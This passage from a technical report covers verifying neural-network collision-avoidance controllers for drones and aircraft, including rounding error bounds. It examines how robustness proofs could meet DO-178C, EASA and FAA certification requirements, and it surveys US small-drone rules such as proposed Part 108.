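where μ is more than twice the largest error that rounding can cause in any one score. This error has to come from a calculation with the actual weights, such as Murray's bound. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary threshold, or a proof for a slightly larger ε, guarantees nothing. If rounding could change a score by at most 0.001, a μ just above 0.002 would be enough, which is tiny on a scale that spans 424. Where a box fails only because of the added margin, the closed-loop analysis can treat both advisories as possible.

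Verification should use the network produced by the last conversion step, after export, rescaling and quantisation. Comparing its weights bit for bit with those in the flight software catches conversion errors. Compiler options that allow additions to be reordered should be off, and the rounding bound should be rechecked whenever the compiler or maths library changes.

Engineers should also replay counterexamples on the drone's own processor, since it may not reproduce every failure found on a desktop computer and may have others. The points where a verifier found the smallest margins are also good tests. If the drone and the desktop disagree at a point where the margin exceeds μ, the rounding bound is wrong or the two are not running the same network.

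For a network with five inputs, engineers can avoid relying on the proof to hold for the flight software by rounding the inputs to the table's grid and recording the advisory for every grid state on the target hardware. This would take about 17 hours for the small-drone grid at 514 microseconds per run, the time Boniol and colleagues measured on a single-board computer.

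## What aviation authorities ask for

Before an aviation authority approves new avionics, the developer has to submit evidence that they are safe. A proof earns certification credit if the authority accepts it in place of tests or other evidence it would normally require. Existing software standards allow credit for formal proofs, but they were written for conventional programs, and most guidance for neural networks is still in draft.

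### Where a network does not fit the software standards

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that RTCA published in 2011 and that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept. Software falls into one of five levels, depending on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. At the higher levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. They must also derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise.

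It is hard to trace a requirement to specific parts of a trained network. An engineer can point to the lines of hand-written logic that command a right turn when an intruder is on the left. But any of the 4,055 parameters in a small-drone network can affect any advisory, and none implements a particular rule.

Measuring coverage is easy but uninformative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a network. A single encounter usually makes some ReLUs active and others inactive, which exercises both branches of the code.

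Collision avoidance is still an easier case than most, because the lookup table gives an exact requirement for the network. Christensen and colleagues require the network to give the same advisory as the table in every grid state. A camera network that has to recognise aircraft has no equivalent table to be checked against.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. They must show that the method is sound and justify each of its assumptions, and they still have to run some tests on the target computer. Most current verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, so a developer would have to add a bound on rounding errors. The property being proved must also come from a requirement. "The advisory must not change within the ADS-B error limits" cannot be that requirement, because it fails at every decision boundary, including those in the table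 itself. A workable requirement might accept any advisory that the table gives in or next to the error box.

DO-330 covers tool qualification. A developer has to qualify a tool if it replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. Qualification has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1 because it can introduce errors into the flight software. A verifier can only miss existing errors, so it needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developers of level A or B software use its proofs to justify dropping other checks. Finding a counterexample doesn't require a qualified tool, because anyone can replay it. A developer who checks every proof certificate with a small separate program could probably qualify that program instead of the verifier, which is much larger and changes often.

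### EASA's objectives on stability and robustness

In 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out the objectives it expects developers to meet. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects. Four of the objectives concern inputs that are noisy or unusual:

- **LM-12:** verify the stability of the trained model across its whole operating domain.
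- **LM-13:** verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions.
- **IMP-09:** verify the stability of the deployed model, which EASA calls the inference model.
- **IMP-10:** verify the robustness of the deployed model in adverse conditions.

EASA uses "stability" and "robustness" differently from verification researchers. In its usage, stability means that the output withstands small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, which is close to what researchers call local robustness. EASA's robustness covers edge cases, inputs from outside the operating domain and, for LM-13, inputs chosen to cause errors. A local robustness proof therefore mainly supports the two stability objectives.

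EASA discusses formal methods under LM-13, where it calls them promising but limited to local evaluations. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, was more positive. It concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in Issue 02, though it recommended no particular tool.

The results described so far could support the four objectives as follows. EASA has not published a matching of results to objectives for these networks, so this one is an interpretation.

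| Result | Objective | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the advisory is constant over a sensor-error box | LM-12 | the rest of the operating domain, and boxes that contain a decision boundary |
| Robust volume ratio for a whole network | LM-12 | boxes outside the sample, and the gaps between boxes |
| Counterexamples from a verifier, used as test cases | LM-13 | sensor faults and traffic outside the table's range |
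| Proof that includes the effect of rounding | IMP-09 | the same parts of the domain as for LM-12 |
| Counterexamples replayed on the drone's processor | IMP-10 | the same conditions as for LM-13 |

The table omits closed-loop proofs because all four objectives concern the network's outputs, not the distance between aircraft. Such a proof would be better evidence for the safety assessment of the whole system.

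Issue 02 also requires the perturbations in a robustness study to represent the operating domain, so an ε taken from ADS-B limits is easier to defend than a round number. Developers choose the stability measure and its acceptable level, so they could propose a robust volume ratio such as 99%. But they must also confirm that the stability checks covered the whole domain. The small-drone study would fall well short of this requirement because it sampled 1% of its boxes and left gaps between them.

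A further objective, IMP-06, requires developers to show that converting and optimising the model for deployment has not damaged its properties. EASA expects this to need specific methods such as formal verification. It allows optimisations at this stage on the condition that they leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and its list of them includes a different number format and the Winograd algorithm. But Jia and Rinard refuted robustness claims for networks that use that algorithm, so developers would need evidence that their own network's behaviour is unchanged.

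### Does a sweep of the grid show robustness?

Christensen and colleagues match their safety nets to 11 of EASA's objectives, including all four above. As evidence, they use the sweep that goes through every grid state and produces the list of exceptions.

The sweep is good evidence for several of these objectives. For example, LM-04 requires a bound on how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. EASA acknowledges that the usual statistical bounds are often too loose for neural networks. With a safety net, the error over the grid states is zero. The team trained and tested on the same data, although EASA wants separate test data for safety-related applications. Their choice is reasonable for a finite table because testing on a held-out sample would check fewer states.

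For LM-12, they argue that stability needs no separate tests because the sweep covers every nominal, edge and corner case. But the sweep checks each state on its own, so it does not test stability, which concerns what happens when noise makes the system mistake one state for another.

The horizontal grid stores relative headings every 9 degrees and fixes the intruder's speed at 200 ft/s. At that speed, the largest velocity error that the ADS-B rule allows can shift the apparent heading by 9.4 degrees, and a shift that large always puts the measured state in a different cell from the true one. The effect on distance is worse at close range. If the intruder is 500 ft away and the position error is up to 304 ft, the software could round the distance to any of six stored values, from 200 to 750 ft. The safety net gives the correct advisory for the cell it looks up, but that advisory may be wrong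 for the intruder's true state.

The sweep proves that the combined system is as stable as the table when the table is read at the nearest grid state, so the network adds no instability. To support LM-12, the team would also have to compare the advisories in all the cells that each error box touches. It could do this with the stored data.

The argument for LM-13 has a similar gap. Christensen and colleagues observe that a simple range check detects any input outside the table. But it misses wrong inputs inside the table, such as a steadily biased position or a false radar track, which are the adverse conditions a collision-avoidance system is most likely to meet.

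For IMP-09 and IMP-10, the evidence about the deployed model comes from a sweep of the trained model. The benchmarks ran on a desktop workstation, and a different processor could round a near-tie the other way. Repeating the sweep on the flight computer would fix this.

### An assurance case for the hybrid ACAS Xu

Objectives and evidence still need an argument that connects them. An assurance case sets out that argument, usually as a diagram that breaks a claim such as "the system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims until each has its own evidence.

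Researchers from Airbus, Thales and ONERA published one for a hybrid ACAS Xu controller, a network with a safety net, in *Toward the Certification of Safety-Related Systems Using ML Techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022). According to Christensen and colleagues, who summarise it, the case links proofs and performance measurements to the objectives of the industry standard on machine learning that was then in preparation. Its central argument has three steps:

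1. The lookup table is the formal specification.
2. A verifier identifies the regions where the network might disagree with the table, and the safety net corrects them.
3. The controller therefore agrees with the table everywhere, which amounts to testing every requirement exhaustively.

The argument depends on its first step being correct, and Boniol and colleagues found that some ACAS Xu tables break rules proposed for the system. The available evidence also covers only part of the claim, because Damour and colleagues verified this controller at only one pair of speeds and with τ at zero.

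### Guidance at the end of 2026

Issue 02 covers systems that assist a human or work under human oversight. Many small drones would have to follow an advisory without waiting for a pilot, and a drone that did so unsupervised would fall into EASA's next category, advanced automation. Proposed Issue 03 covers that category, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and was open for comment from 3 June to 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described it as proposed.

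According to Christensen and colleagues, the draft renumbers objectives LM-12 and LM-13 as SU-LM-12 and SU-LM-13, and merges IMP-09 and IMP-10 into SU-IMP-07. It also splits the generalisation objective, LM-04, into a bound that developers must give in advance and one that they verify afterwards. A sweep of the grid can satisfy only the verification part.

Concept papers are guidance, and binding rules need a separate process. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's September paper still listed it as a proposal.

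Industry is writing a standard through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, known as G-34 in the United States and WG-114 in Europe. The committee began with a review of the gaps in existing standards, published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Its standard for machine learning, ARP6983 or ED-324, went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, however, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

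The standard may not cover collision avoidance even once it is published. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA will also initially accept machine learning only at the lower levels. Developers normally build TCAS software for airliners to level B. A lower level might be justified for a small drone because it carries no passengers, but the aircraft it has to avoid may carry many.

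The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of detailed objectives. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and lists unmanned aircraft among the suitable places to gain experience. It limits early approvals to networks that no longer learn once they are in service, a condition the collision-avoidance networks meet.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA worries ARP6983 focuses on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed six characteristics it wants developers to turn into requirements and support with evidence. One of them is sensitivity, the change in a model's output when its input changes slightly. A robustness proof would be direct evidence about sensitivity and could in principle provide a guarantee, whereas tests check only a sample of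 inputs.

### The functions closest to approval

The neural network that has gone furthest in the FAA's approval process recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins Aerospace built it as a compact replacement for a slow algorithm, much as the collision-avoidance networks replace a large table. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how a particular project may show compliance. The FAA did not relax any requirements to accommodate the neural network. An approved issue paper settles what evidence the company needs, but it does not approve the equipment.

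A camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft is closer to collision avoidance. It was designed for level C. The company applied for certification, and both the FAA and EASA issued project documents for it. Daedalean planned to have it certified in 2023, but Bezzecchi and colleagues later wrote that they expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025.

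For the highest design assurance level, DAL A, there is only research. In July 2026 the FAA published a GE report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which applies a method called Overarching Properties. The method replaces the objectives of DO-178C with an argument that the developers have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it correctly and that anything else it does is acceptably safe. This argument could include a robustness proof, because the method does not prescribe the type of evidence.

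No authority appears to have accepted a robustness proof of a neural network for certification credit. The published account of the Collins agreement mentions test results but no formal proof, and EASA still describes formal methods as a promising way to comply. A developer who wanted credit would have to negotiate it for a specific project, through an issue paper in the United States or a certification review item with EASA.

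### Rules for small drones in the United States

Many small drones never go through this process. In the United States they can fly commercially without an airworthiness certificate, so DO-178C does not automatically apply to them. An operator needs an FAA waiver or exemption to fly beyond visual line of sight and has to show, among other things, how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

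GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that approved waivers have mostly relied on receiving ADS-B signals. Operators and others in the industry told GAO that this works better than cameras, acoustic sensors or radar. Some thought combining these methods could be safer, but extra sensors add weight. Because the waivers mostly rely on ADS-B, its legal error limits are a sensible basis for a robustness study, at least for intruders that broadcast.

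Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters might not broadcast ADS-B signals, and the FAA generally prohibits small drones from doing so, to avoid overloading the system. Two drones that depend on ADS-B therefore cannot detect each other. The FAA wants a new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, but GAO found that the agency had not set clear roles or technical milestones for this work. GAO recommended that it do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

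A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace most waivers with standing requirements. The FAA published it in August 2025 and reopened it for comment in January 2026, asking in particular about right of way and detect-and-avoid, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff attributed the delay partly to not wanting to lock the rule into one technology. Such a rule should allow either a lookup table or a neural network.

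Small drones now yield to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would instead require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to the drone, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The crewed aircraft's pilot might not see a small drone in time, and the drone's network cannot respond to an aircraft that its sensors miss. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.
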